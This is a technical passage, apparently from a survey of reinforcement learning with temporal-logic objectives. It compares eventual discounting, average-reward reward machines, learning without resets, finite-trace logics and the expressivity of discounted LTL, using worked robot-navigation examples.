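Setting λ to 1 removes the penalty for long gaps, because only visits to an accepting state then reduce the weight of later rewards. Voloshin, Verma and Yue proposed this in 2023 and called it eventual discounting. A run with K visits earns 1 − λ_Bᴷ, which equals the exit probability in the scheme of Hahn and colleagues if e = 1 − λ_B. Hahn and colleagues had already published a version with a factor of 1 between rewards in 2020.

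Only the credit for failed runs remains as a source of error, and it is easy to bound. Since 1 − λ_Bᴷ is at most (1 − λ_B)K, the agent's chosen policy falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

(1 − λ_B) × (average number of accepting visits in failed runs)

where successful runs count as 0 in the average. At the old post with δ = 0.001, the robot makes 1,000 such visits on average. The bound is 0.01 for λ_B = 0.99999, but for λ_B = 0.99 it is 10 and therefore useless. A designer who knows a limit on these visits can choose λ_B accordingly.

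A factor of 1 also creates a problem for the learning algorithm. Suppose the robot can go from the hall to a safe post or to a yard, and stays wherever it goes. Most algorithms look for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, the equation for W given earlier, which here becomes:

W(*post*) = (1 − λ_B) + λ_B · W(*post*)

W(*yard*) = λ · W(*yard*)

The first line gives W(*post*) = 1. If λ is below 1, the second line gives W(*yard*) = 0, which is correct because the robot never earns anything there. But if λ = 1, any value of W(*yard*) satisfies the second line. With W(*yard*) = 2, all the equations hold and the robot goes to the yard.

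For a fixed policy, the solution is unique if λ is below 1. When λ = 1, it is unique only if the designer sets the value to 0 in every rejecting loop, a group of non-accepting states that the agent never leaves. A table of values that starts at 0 stays at 0 in such loops. If the table starts at 1 everywhere, Q-learning cannot lower any estimate, as Bozkurt and colleagues point out for the random-exit scheme. Neural networks are riskier than tables because they share parameters between states. Learning about the post can change the estimate for the yard, and nothing in the equation returns it to 0.

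### Average rewards

The average-reward objective is the expected average of the first t rewards as t grows without limit, so it weights early and late steps equally. For F *charger*, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the robot first reaches the charger. The average is 1 if the robot ever gets there and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. For G ¬*stairs*, the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the robot touches the stairs and 0 afterwards.

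Alur and colleagues proved that this approach fails for GF *post* if the machine reads only labels. For example, suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit to the post. A robot that returns every 100 steps averages 0.01 per step, while one with a 50% chance of staying there forever averages 0.5 in expectation, although only the first is certain to satisfy the formula.

If the machine has more memory, the problem still arises, but at longer gaps between visits. Any correct machine has to give more reward per step in a cycle where the robot is always at its post than in a cycle where it never is. The machine has finitely many such cycles, so there is a smallest difference in reward between the two kinds. If the robot stays away long enough between visits, the machine repeats a cycle without visits many times, and the average reward comes as close as we like to that of never visiting.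 The agent will then prefer to stay at the post permanently, even if that is slightly risky.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that a translation does exist if the machine's input also includes the environment's states and the agent's actions. Memory is still necessary. The paper's example is a car that has to visit a petrol station exactly once. One visit has no effect on the long-run average, so rewards that depend only on the current transition cannot distinguish a car that stops once from a car that never stops. A machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves this by giving a reward of 1 per step in the one-visit state.

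The general construction uses end components, which are sets of states, with some allowed actions in each state, where the agent can stay forever and still reach every state in the set from every other. The paper first assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. It forms the product of the environment with a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts a run if, for at least one of its pairs of state sets, the run visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. With probability 1, a run is accepted exactly when it ends up in an accepting end component.

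With the task GF *charger*, the hall and the charger may belong to the same accepting component. If every step in that component earned a reward of 1, the robot could collect the full reward by standing in the hall. The construction therefore selects smaller components with exactly one allowed action per state, so that a robot that stays in one keeps visiting the charger. Only runs that always follow these actions from some point on get an average reward of 1. A robot that needs 1,000 steps for each round gets the same average as one that never leaves the charger, so the machine avoids the problem with rare visits.

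The full theorem drops the assumption about possible transitions. The designer needs only the states, actions and labels, and there is no parameter to tune. But the machine is specific to one environment, so the designer has to construct another for each new building.

The paper's algorithm learns from average rewards by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems. The satisfaction probabilities of its policies converge in the limit to the highest possible one. Unlike earlier convergence proofs, the paper's proof needs no assumptions about the Markov chains that policies produce. But there is no bound on how long convergence takes, and PAC-MDP learning remains impossible.

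### Learning without resets

The methods so far usually reset the agent to its initial state during training, which is impossible in many real systems. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) instead train the agent in a single uninterrupted run. They argue that discounting suits this setting poorly because the discount factor needed depends on unknown dynamics and most algorithms become unstable as the factor approaches 1.

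Without resets, an agent can't recover from an irreversible mistake. The method therefore assumes that the environment is communicating, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other under some policy. A building with a stairwell that the robot can't leave is not communicating. The results also extend to weakly communicating environments, which meet a looser version of this condition.

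The formulas must be absolute liveness properties, which are formulas φ equivalent to F φ. Nothing the agent does in finite time can violate such a formula. GF *charger* and FG *charger* qualify, but G ¬*stairs* does not. A designer can always replace φ by F φ, though this may change the task considerably. For example, replacing G ¬*stairs* by F G ¬*stairs* allows any number of falls, as long as they eventually stop.

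Even if the environment is communicating, its product with the automaton may not be. In the automaton for FG *charger*, for example, one wrong jump leads to a trap state with no way out. Kazemi and colleagues construct reward machines that keep the product communicating by disregarding failed attempts, which is harmless for absolute liveness properties. In their experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies without resets, including in cases where earlier methods failed. It can also maximise an ordinary average reward, such as energy saved, among the policies that satisfy the formula.

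### Which translations can exist

Alur and colleagues also consider reductions that give rewards in a modified environment, such as one with random exits. The agent must be able to simulate the modified environment by acting in the real one, without knowing its probabilities. Random exits can also replace a second discount factor. To get the effect of λ_B in some states and λ elsewhere, the agent uses λ everywhere, ends the run in those states with probability 1 − λ_B/λ, and multiplies their rewards by λ/λ_B.

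Such reductions still cannot make LTL as robust as discounted rewards. With discounted rewards, the best policy for a slightly wrong model is nearly the best in reality. Plain LTL lacks this robustness, as the leap across the stairwell showed. Suppose a reduction turned G ¬*stairs* into discounted rewards so that nearly optimal policies for the rewards were also nearly optimal for the formula. A small error in the original model causes only a small error in the modified one, so the formula would be robust too. Alur and colleagues conclude that no such reduction exists if each step of the modified environment takes at most a fixed number of real steps.

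Their paper ended with four open questions, and most of them now have answers:

| Question in 2021 | Status |
|---|---|
| Can every LTL formula be translated into a reward machine with average rewards, given the states, actions and labels? | Yes, since 2024 |
| Can a reduction that modifies the environment step by step preserve optimal policies without knowledge of the probabilities? | Yes for average rewards, since the product with the 2024 machine is such a reduction |
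| Is there a robust reduction to discounted rewards if one step may take unboundedly many real steps? | Apparently still open |
| Does any algorithm converge in the limit for all of LTL? | Yes, since 2024 |

A positive answer to the third question might have little practical use, because simulating one step of the modified environment could take arbitrarily long. Extra knowledge helps more, since according to Alur and colleagues, PAC algorithms for LTL exist if the agent knows in advance which transitions have nonzero probability.

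### Finite traces

A designer can also give up infinite traces and use LTLf, which has the syntax of LTL but describes traces that end. An ordinary finite automaton can check an LTLf formula, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the automaton accepts at the end of the episode. With a fixed episode length, the task is finitary, so PAC-MDP learning is possible and the expected reward equals the probability of success.

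Nothing that happens after the deadline affects whether the formula is satisfied. On a finite trace, GF *charger* and FG *charger* both mean only that the robot is at the charger at the last step, so a robot that patrols and one that parks can both satisfy either formula. If the episode has no fixed length and instead succeeds as soon as some prefix satisfies the formula, the task is again an "eventually" task, and the impossibility results apply.

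Two recent extensions, LTLf+ and PPLTL+, can describe infinite traces through statements about their prefixes. LTLf+ extends LTLf, while PPLTL+ extends PPLTL, a logic of finite traces that is evaluated at the last step and uses the past operators "yesterday" and "since" in place of "next" and "until". In PPLTL+, the proposition *charger* is true of a prefix if the robot is at the charger at the prefix's last step.

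| PPLTL+ formula | Prefixes that must satisfy the inner formula | Same task in LTL |
|---|---|---|
| ∃ *charger* | at least one | F *charger* |
| ∀ ¬*stairs* | all | G ¬*stairs* |
| ∀∃ *charger* | infinitely many | GF *charger* |
| ∃∀ *charger* | all but finitely many | FG *charger* |

Combined with "and", "or" and "not", these four forms express everything that LTL can. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses them to find policies for known MDPs. It builds a finite automaton for each inner formula, turns these into simple LDBAs and combines them into one Büchi automaton. This avoids making a Büchi automaton deterministic, which is a notorious bottleneck. The translation scales better for PPLTL, whose automata can be exponentially larger than the formula, than for LTLf, whose automata can be doubly exponentially larger. For learning, however, the extensions have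 the same difficulties as LTL.

The approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Objective preserved | Knowledge of the environment required | Learnability guarantee | Memory of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted LTL, one shared factor | expected satisfaction value | none | PAC-MDP | state of the reward machine |
| LTL with random exits or two discount factors | satisfaction probability, if the parameters suit the environment | enough about the probabilities to choose the parameters | convergence for the chosen parameters | state of the LDBA |
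| LTL with eventual discounting | satisfaction probability, up to an error | a limit on accepting visits in failed runs, to bound the error | none unless values in rejecting loops stay at 0 | state of the LDBA |
| LTL with average rewards | satisfaction probability | states, actions and labels | convergence in the limit | state of the reward machine |
| Absolute liveness with average rewards, no resets | satisfaction probability | that it is at least weakly communicating | convergence in the limit | state of the reward machine |
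| LTLf with a fixed deadline | probability of success by the deadline | none | PAC-MDP | state of the finite automaton and the time left |
| LTLf+ and PPLTL+ | satisfaction probability | all transition probabilities | none, as the method is for planning | state of the Büchi automaton |

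## Which tasks discounted LTL can and cannot express

Discounting makes a formula learnable and easy to turn into rewards because its score depends mostly on the near future. For the same reason, a discounted formula can describe a different task than it does in plain LTL. Formulas about doing something soon, or keeping something up for as long as possible, mostly keep their meaning, but formulas about what happens forever do not. The calculations below use λ = 0.99 for every operator, which gives a half-life of 69 steps, unless otherwise stated.

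### Tasks that suit the language

Four common kinds of task have short formulas with sensible scores:

| Task | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the charger soon | F *charger* | λⁿ, where n is the step of arrival |
| Put off a fall | G ¬*stairs* | 1 − λⁿ, where n is the step of the first fall |
| Visit the kitchen, then the office | F(*kitchen* ∧ F *office*) | λᵐ, where m is the first step at the office after a visit to the kitchen |
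| Answer requests quickly | G(*request* → F *answer*) | 1 minus the largest λⁱ(1 − λᵈ), where d is the wait after a request at step i |

The third formula allows the robot to visit the office before the kitchen. A designer who doesn't want this can add ¬*office* U *kitchen*.

*A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (Aiba, Waga and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six tasks that people commonly write as the fourth formula. They differ in whether several requests may be pending at once, whether one response settles all of them, and whether a response may come without a request. The formula fits a waiter, who settles every call from a table by coming once, but not a vending machine, which must give two cans after taking two coins. If the coins go in at steps 0 and 1 and a single can drops at step 3, the score is 0.970, as though both customers had been served. Two of the six types require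 a separate response for each request, and no LTL formula can express them, because a finite automaton cannot count an unlimited number of pending requests. Discounting changes how the formula scores delays but does not solve this problem.

Deadlines also fit the language, although discounting is gradual. Let D₀ be *charger*, and let Dₖ be *charger* ∨ ¬X¬Dₖ₋₁. The combination ¬X¬ leaves a value of 1 unchanged, so D₃₀ scores 1 whenever the robot arrives by step 30. If it doesn't, the value starts at 0 in the innermost layer and each further layer raises it a little, to 1 − λ³⁰ = 0.260 at the outside. The expected score is then

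0.260 + 0.740 × (probability of arriving by step 30)

and an agent that maximises it also maximises the probability of meeting the deadline. It has no reason to arrive at step 5 rather than step 30.

### Success and failure in the wrong order

In plain LTL, whether GF p and FG p hold depends on the infinite future, which has little weight under discounting. Three traces can illustrate this. In the first, p holds from step 0 to step 499 and never again. In the second, p holds at every odd step forever. In the third, p holds from step 100 onwards.

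| Trace | GF p in LTL | Score of GF p | FG p in LTL | Score of FG p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p for 500 steps, then never | false | 0.993 | false | 0.993 |
| p at every odd step | true | 0.990 | false | 0.010 |
| p from step 100 onwards | true | 0.366 | true | 0.366 |

The first trace violates both formulas but scores highest on both. For GF p, its only gap starts at step 500 and has a penalty of 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007, while the second trace's one-step gap at the start has a penalty of 0.01. For FG p, a 500-step block at the start scores almost as high as an endless one, and waiting 100 steps for an endless block lowers the score by nearly two thirds.

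A cleverer formula cannot avoid such reversals. Suppose that some strictly discounted formula never gives a trace that violates GF p a higher score than a trace that satisfies it. Take any trace s that satisfies GF p and any trace f that violates it. We can copy the first T steps of f and let p hold forever after. The result satisfies GF p, and its score is within λᵀ of the score of f, because the two traces agree for T steps. We can also copy the first T steps of s and let p never hold again. This trace violates GF p and scores within λᵀ of s. By assumption, the altered f scores at least as much as the altered s, so

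score of f + λᵀ ≥ score of s − λᵀ

for every T. The score of f is therefore at least the score of s, and by assumption it is also at most that, so the two are equal. Since s and f were arbitrary, the formula gives every trace the same score. A formula that distinguishes between any traces at all must therefore rank some failure of GF p above some success. The proof also works for FG p and for formulas with different discount factors.

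This argument does not work for F p or G p. If s has already reached p within its first T steps, it still satisfies F p after the alteration. Every trace that satisfies F p scores above 0, and all others score 0. For G p, a trace that satisfies the formula scores 1, and all others score less. Individual traces are therefore ordered correctly for both formulas, and problems arise only when the agent has to weigh uncertain outcomes.

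### Speed against certainty

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that reaches the charger at step 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck, or a long route that always arrives at step 60. Under plain LTL, the long route is better because it satisfies F *charger* with probability 1, compared with 0.6 for the shortcut. Under discounted LTL with a discount factor of 0.99, the expected value of F *charger* is 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594 on the shortcut and 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.547 on the long route, so the agent takes the shortcut.

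Because the half-life is 69 steps, halving the chance of success lowers the discounted value as much as arriving 69 steps later. The shortcut's 60% chance of success lowers it as much as a delay of about 51 steps. The long route takes 59 steps more than the shortcut, so the shortcut has the higher value.

For G ¬*stairs*, the agent may prefer a policy that is certain to fail late over one that will probably never fail. A robot that is sure to fall at step 300 scores 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.951, while one that falls at step 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise never falls scores 0.901. This preference comes from the same insensitivity to rare or distant failure that makes the formula learnable.

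Some LTL formulas escape these trade-offs altogether, namely the finitary ones, which the first H steps decide. The formula *up* ∨ X *up* scores 1 if the arm is up at once and λ if it goes up one step later. A designer who does not care about the difference can delay the credit for the early case and write

X *up* ∨ (*up* ∧ X *true*)

which scores λ on every success and 0 on every failure. The expected score is then λ times the satisfaction probability. For a longer formula, the designer can split the task into cases by the labels seen on the way and award λᴴ only at step H, although the number of cases may be large.

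Only finitary formulas allow such an exact match. Suppose that, in every MDP, a discounted formula ranks policies by their probability of satisfying an LTL formula. Then among traces with the same first label, all those that satisfy the LTL formula must have one score, and all those that violate it must have a lower one. But two traces that agree for long enough have almost the same score, so they must both satisfy the LTL formula or both violate it, and a fixed number of initial steps determines which. The LTL formulas that discounted LTL can reproduce exactly are therefore the ones that Yang and colleagues proved to be PAC-MDP learnable.

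### Raising the discount factor

An obvious remedy is to move λ closer to 1. The long route to the charger scores higher than the shortcut when λ is above 0.6^(1/59) ≈ 0.9914. At λ = 0.995, the long route scores 0.740 and the shortcut scores 0.597.

For a single F or G applied to a proposition in any finite MDP, every policy that is optimal for the score is also optimal for LTL once λ is close enough to 1. This follows from the same argument as for the two-factor schemes for ordinary LTL, because the value of each policy tends to its satisfaction probability as λ tends to 1. As with those schemes, how close λ must be to 1 depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

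Raising λ also corrects the comparison between the first two traces for GF p. At λ = 0.999, p for 500 steps scores 0.394 and p at every odd step scores 0.999. But for some traces no λ below 1 is high enough. Let p hold exactly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. This trace satisfies GF p. The gap after step 2ᵏ begins at step 2ᵏ + 1 and lasts 2ᵏ − 1 steps, so with x = λ^(2ᵏ) its penalty is approximately

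x(1 − x)

which is at most ¼. From one gap to the next, x is squared. For λ close to 1, the values of x start near 1 and fall towards 0, and one of them always lands between 0.382 and 0.618, because 0.618² = 0.382. Within this range the penalty is at least 0.236. The score of GF p therefore stays between about 0.75 and 0.77:

| λ | Half-life in steps | Score of GF p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.756 |
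| 0.999 | 693 | 0.760 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 0.754 |
| 0.99999 | 69,314 | 0.750 |

The gaps grow in proportion to the time that has passed, so a longer half-life only means that a later gap determines the score. If the gaps grow even faster, the score may not converge as λ approaches 1. For example, if p holds at steps 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, the score of GF p is 0.027 at λ = 0.9999 and 0.481 at λ = 0.99999.

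A finite-memory policy in a finite MDP does not produce gaps that grow like this. On its runs, either p eventually stops occurring or the gaps stay short compared with a long enough half-life, so the value of GF p tends to the satisfaction probability as the half-life grows. But the agent chooses a new policy for each λ, and the policy's memory may grow with the half-life. An optimal policy can therefore fail the LTL task at every λ.

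The patrolling robot described earlier, which can be at its post only on every other step, is a mild example. Without lowering its score, it could leave for good from step 23 at λ = 0.9, from step 460 at λ = 0.99, and from step 6,906 at λ = 0.999. Continuing the patrol is also optimal, so the score does not determine whether the robot stays or leaves.

A more serious example is the task F *charger* ∧ G ¬*stairs*. Suppose the robot may wait in the hall for as long as it likes before it chooses a route, and slips in the corridor with probability 0.6. The corridor satisfies the LTL formula with probability 0.4, and crossing the top of the stairs never satisfies it. If the robot waits and then crosses the stairs at step k, it reaches the charger at step k + 1 and scores

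min{λᵏ⁺¹, 1 − λᵏ}

It can make both terms roughly ½ by waiting for about one half-life.

| λ | Corridor at once | Wait, then cross the stairs | Best step for crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.392 | 0.495 | 68 |
| 0.999 | 0.399 | 0.4996 | 692 |
| limit as λ tends to 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | no limit |

The agent deliberately breaks the safety rule at every λ from 0.99 upwards because each half of the conjunction gives partial credit, and the agent can collect both credits by timing the violation. As before, the designer can avoid the problem by writing ¬*stairs* U *charger* instead.

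Other methods can misrank the same traces. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) translates formulas about real-valued signals, such as a robot's distance from a wall, into rewards. Like the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, it uses two discount factors. These are 1 − r in accepting states and 1 − r² elsewhere, and each accepting state gives a reward of r. If being at p counts as accepting and r is 0.01, the trace with 500 steps of p earns 0.993 and the trace with p at every odd step earns 0.990, the same scores as in discounted LTL. Reducing r reverses the order, which is also the remedy there.

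### Goals that earn no credit

The value of a conjunction is the minimum of the values of its parts, so F a ∧ F b is worth λ raised to the step at which the robot reaches the later of the two goals. Suppose λ = 0.99 and the robot has two parcels to deliver, but cannot deliver the second before step 100. If it delivers the second at step 100, it scores 0.366 whether it delivers the first at step 5 or step 99. The robot has no reason to deliver the first parcel sooner unless waiting might delay the second.

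Using different discount factors does little to change this. In F₁ a ∧ F₂ b, the score is the smaller of two numbers, so improving the larger one does not raise it. Writing the task as F(a ∧ F b) fixes the order of the deliveries, but with one shared factor the score still depends only on the time of the last delivery, as it did for the taxi ride.

An averaging operator would give credit for both parcels, scoring 0.659 for deliveries at steps 5 and 100, and 0.368 for steps 99 and 100. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* handles conjunctions this way, tracking a copy of the automaton for each part and rewarding the agent with the average of the copies' rewards. The paper argues that maximising the reward of every copy then maximises the joint reward, which is true if one policy can maximise them all. If no policy can, averaging can lead the agent to complete only half of the task.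 Suppose one plan is certain to deliver the first parcel and never delivers the second, and another delivers both with probability 0.4 and neither otherwise. Ignoring delays, the first plan scores higher under the average, 0.5 to 0.4, while the second scores higher under the minimum, 0.4 to 0. Neither rule is right for every pair of goals, and discounted LTL offers only the minimum.

### Counting steps

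A designer may want the robot to spend as many steps as possible at its charger, with earlier steps counting for more. As a reward this is trivial. A machine with a single state pays 1 − λ whenever p holds, and the value of a trace is

C = (1 − λ) × (sum of λᵗ over all steps t at which p holds)

Awarding a full point per step instead would only multiply every value by 1/(1 − λ). A counting argument proves that no uniformly discounted formula has the value C on every trace.

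On any trace, the reward machine of a formula ends up in a single strongly connected component, where the rewards are either all 0 or all 1 − λ. If it enters this component after N steps, the value of the trace is the discounted sum of the first N rewards, plus either 0 or λᴺ. The machine has finitely many transitions, so there are only finitely many possible values for each N. The formula's possible values are therefore countable, because they can be listed starting with those for N = 0, then those for N = 1, and so on.

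C, however, takes uncountably many values. If λ is at least ½, C takes every value between 0 and 1, because we can reach any target by going through the steps in order and letting p hold whenever this does not push the sum above the target. If λ is below ½, each step weighs more than all later steps together, so different traces have different values of C, and there are uncountably many traces. Since the formula takes only countably many values, C must differ from it on some trace.

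For λ = 0.99 we can name such a trace. The scoring rules start from 0 and 1 and do nothing except multiply by 0.99, subtract from 1 and choose the larger or smaller of two numbers. Under strict discounting some step always attains the supremum in the rule for "until", so finitely many of these operations produce each value. Every score is therefore a decimal that ends after finitely many digits. If p holds at every odd step, C is

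λ / (1 + λ) = 0.99 / 1.99 = 99/199 = 0.49748…

whose digits never end, because 199 is a prime number other than 2 or 5. Since the scoring rules allow only countably many values for any finite set of discount factors, giving the operators different factors does not help.

A formula can come close to C, however. Let K₀ be a formula that is always false, and define

Kₙ = (p ∧ ¬X¬Kₙ₋₁) ∨ (¬p ∧ X Kₙ₋₁)

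If p holds now, the first half applies and has the value (1 − λ) + λ · V(Kₙ₋₁, 1). Otherwise, the second half applies, with value λ · V(Kₙ₋₁, 1). Kₙ therefore adds up exactly the rewards of the first n steps, and its value is within λⁿ of C. The same recursion can reproduce any reward machine whose rewards are all 0 or 1 − λ.

For an error of at most 0.01, the formula needs 459 layers. Each layer contains the next one twice, so the formula written out in full would contain about 10¹³⁸ copies of the innermost layer. Software can store each layer once, but no one could check the task by reading the formula, and being able to do so is a main reason to use a formula. For counting steps, the one-state machine is a better choice.

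### Other languages for tasks

Plain LTL and discounted LTL each express tasks that the other cannot. Plain LTL can require an agent to keep visiting a post forever, however rarely, while discounted LTL can prefer an early arrival to a late one. The logic of Almagor and colleagues has both the ordinary "until" and the discounted one, and it contains both plain and discounted LTL. It can also express the discounted "next". With the discount function η(i) = λⁱ⁺¹, the formula *false* U_η Xφ has the value λ · V(φ, 1), because only the term for i = 0 can be positive.

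In their logic, a designer can combine a strict requirement with a graded one. If G and the first F have no discount, GF *post* ∧ F_0.99 *charger* scores 0 unless the robot visits its post infinitely often. If it does, the score is higher the sooner the robot reaches the charger. Neither plain LTL nor strictly discounted LTL can express this task. Alur and colleagues exclude such tasks to get a learning guarantee.

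Every uniformly discounted formula has a reward machine, but the one-state machine for C has no formula, so reward machines are strictly more expressive. With different discount factors, neither language contains the other, since F₁ *a* ∨ F₂ *b* has no reward machine. A reward machine whose discounted rewards continue forever assigns a number to every infinite trace, and it can express preferences for speed that LTL cannot. Shao ranks reward machines below LTL, arguing that they are equivalent to regular expressions and cannot express specifications over infinite sequences, but that argument applies to machines that detect when the agent has completed a task.

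Ordinary reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, action and next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can capture, to test the "reward hypothesis" that all goals and purposes can be represented as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. One kind of task they considered is a set of acceptable policies. A reward captures such a task if every policy in the set is optimal and all other policies score lower.

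They found simple tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one, the agent has two states and two actions, and must choose a different action in each state. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so choosing the same action everywhere is optimal too. In another, the agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever it likes. Discounted LTL can describe this behaviour if the labels record the agent's moves:

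G *north* ∨ G *south* ∨ G *east* ∨ G *west*

The reward machine records the direction of the first move, so an agent that never changes direction scores 1 and any other agent scores less. The two-state task works similarly. Let *m* mean that the agent takes action 1 in the first state or action 2 in the second. The formula G *m* ∨ G ¬*m* then gives both acceptable policies a score of 1 and the other two a lower score, provided the agent visits both states.

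Another of their examples is a task that no trace-scoring language in this comparison can express. The designer accepts a policy that chooses action 1 in some state and rejects one that chooses action 2 there, but neither policy ever reaches that state. The two policies produce the same runs, so, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also points out, no reward can give them different values. This matters little in practice unless the designer expects to use the policy from a different starting point.

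Abel and colleagues also showed that such failures are common. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting found some sets that no Markov reward could express. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward in polynomial time if one exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. Under uniform discounting, one machine per formula works in every environment, but it captures the discounted task.

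Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating objectives in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They considered only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone. They found that reward machines, LTL and average rewards can each express a task that the other two cannot.

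Discounted LTL is not one of the 17, but some of the proofs about them apply to it. LTL gives every trace a value of 0 or 1, so in a deterministic environment it cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order. The discounted formula F *charger* can, because it gives routes of 2, 3 and 4 steps values of 0.980, 0.970 and 0.961. Conversely, a small change in a policy changes its value only slightly under a discounted reward machine or a uniformly discounted formula, but can make its value jump under LTL. Suppose the robot is on the landing between the staircases and chooses the dangerous side with probability x at each step. The probability of satisfying G ¬*stairs* is 1 if x = 0 and 0 for every x above 0. If the dangerous side causes a fall with probability 0.01 per step, the discounted value at x = 0.001 is still 0.999. No uniformly discounted formula can give every x above 0 the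 same value and x = 0 a higher one.

Languages that average a score over traces, including plain LTL and all versions of discounted LTL, also cannot express a probability threshold. Subramani and colleagues consider a designer who wants some outcome to have a probability of at least 0.5 and doesn't care how far above 0.5 it is. Suppose one action always leads to the outcome and another never does, with average scores u and v. Tossing a fair coin between them meets the threshold and scores (u + v)/2. The designer considers this as good as certain success, so (u + v)/2 must equal u. But then u = v, and certain failure scores just as well. The designer therefore has to impose the threshold outside the formula.

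| Language | A task it can express but uniformly discounted LTL cannot | A task uniformly discounted LTL can express but it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LTL | visit the post forever, however rarely | prefer an earlier arrival |
| Logic of Almagor and colleagues | visit the post forever and also reach the charger soon | none |
| Discounted LTL with different factors | F₁ *a* ∨ F₂ *b* | none |
| Reward machines with discounted rewards | earn a point for every step at the charger | none |
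| Markov rewards, discounted | earn a point for every step at the charger | always move in the same direction |
| Markov rewards, averaged over time | maximise the long-run share of steps at the charger | prefer an earlier arrival |

### The discount factor as part of the task

Whether the reversals above are errors depends on what the designer wanted. Alur and colleagues consider the preference for early success and late failure desirable because it expresses promptness. A designer may also need a robot to patrol only for an eight-hour shift, which is 288,000 steps at ten steps per second. With a half-life of 43,350 steps, or about 72 minutes, a patrol that visits the post every minute scores 0.90 for GF *post* if it stops after four hours and 0.99 if it stops after eight. For that designer, these scores are more useful than LTL, under which both patrols fail.

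The objection is that λ then becomes part of the task. At λ = 0.99, GF p ranks p holding for 500 steps above p holding at every odd step, and at λ = 0.999 the ranking is reversed. Someone who reads the formula without knowing λ and the length of a step therefore cannot tell which behaviour it favours. Reinforcement learning engineers often treat λ as a technical setting and adjust it until training works. Abel and colleagues treat it as part of the environment, although they show that some tasks remain inexpressible even when the designer can choose it freely. In discounted LTL it is part of the task, so an engineer who lowers it to speed up training changes what the agent should do.

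A designer can choose λ by deciding what chance of reaching the charger at once is as good as certain arrival after 100 steps. If the answer is 90%, then λ¹⁰⁰ = 0.9 and λ ≈ 0.99895. The same λ implies that an 81% chance at once is as good as certain arrival after 200 steps, so the designer can test whether exponential discounting fits by checking whether they agree. A designer who considers any arrival after step 150 useless should specify a deadline instead. These preferences don't depend on how slippery the floor is, so λ, unlike the penalty for stepping on the stairs, doesn't need retuning for each building.

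A single discount factor may still not be enough when a task's requirements have different time scales. For example, the robot might need to reach its charger within minutes and stay off the stairs for a year. With a half-life of one minute, a fall after an hour lowers the score of G ¬*stairs* by only 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸. With a half-life of one year, arriving after ten minutes instead of one lowers the score of F *charger* by only about 0.00001. No shared factor gives both requirements a meaningful effect on the score. Separate factors would express the task properly, and it would remain learnable in principle, but an exact reward machine and an optimal policy with finite memory would no longer be guaranteed.
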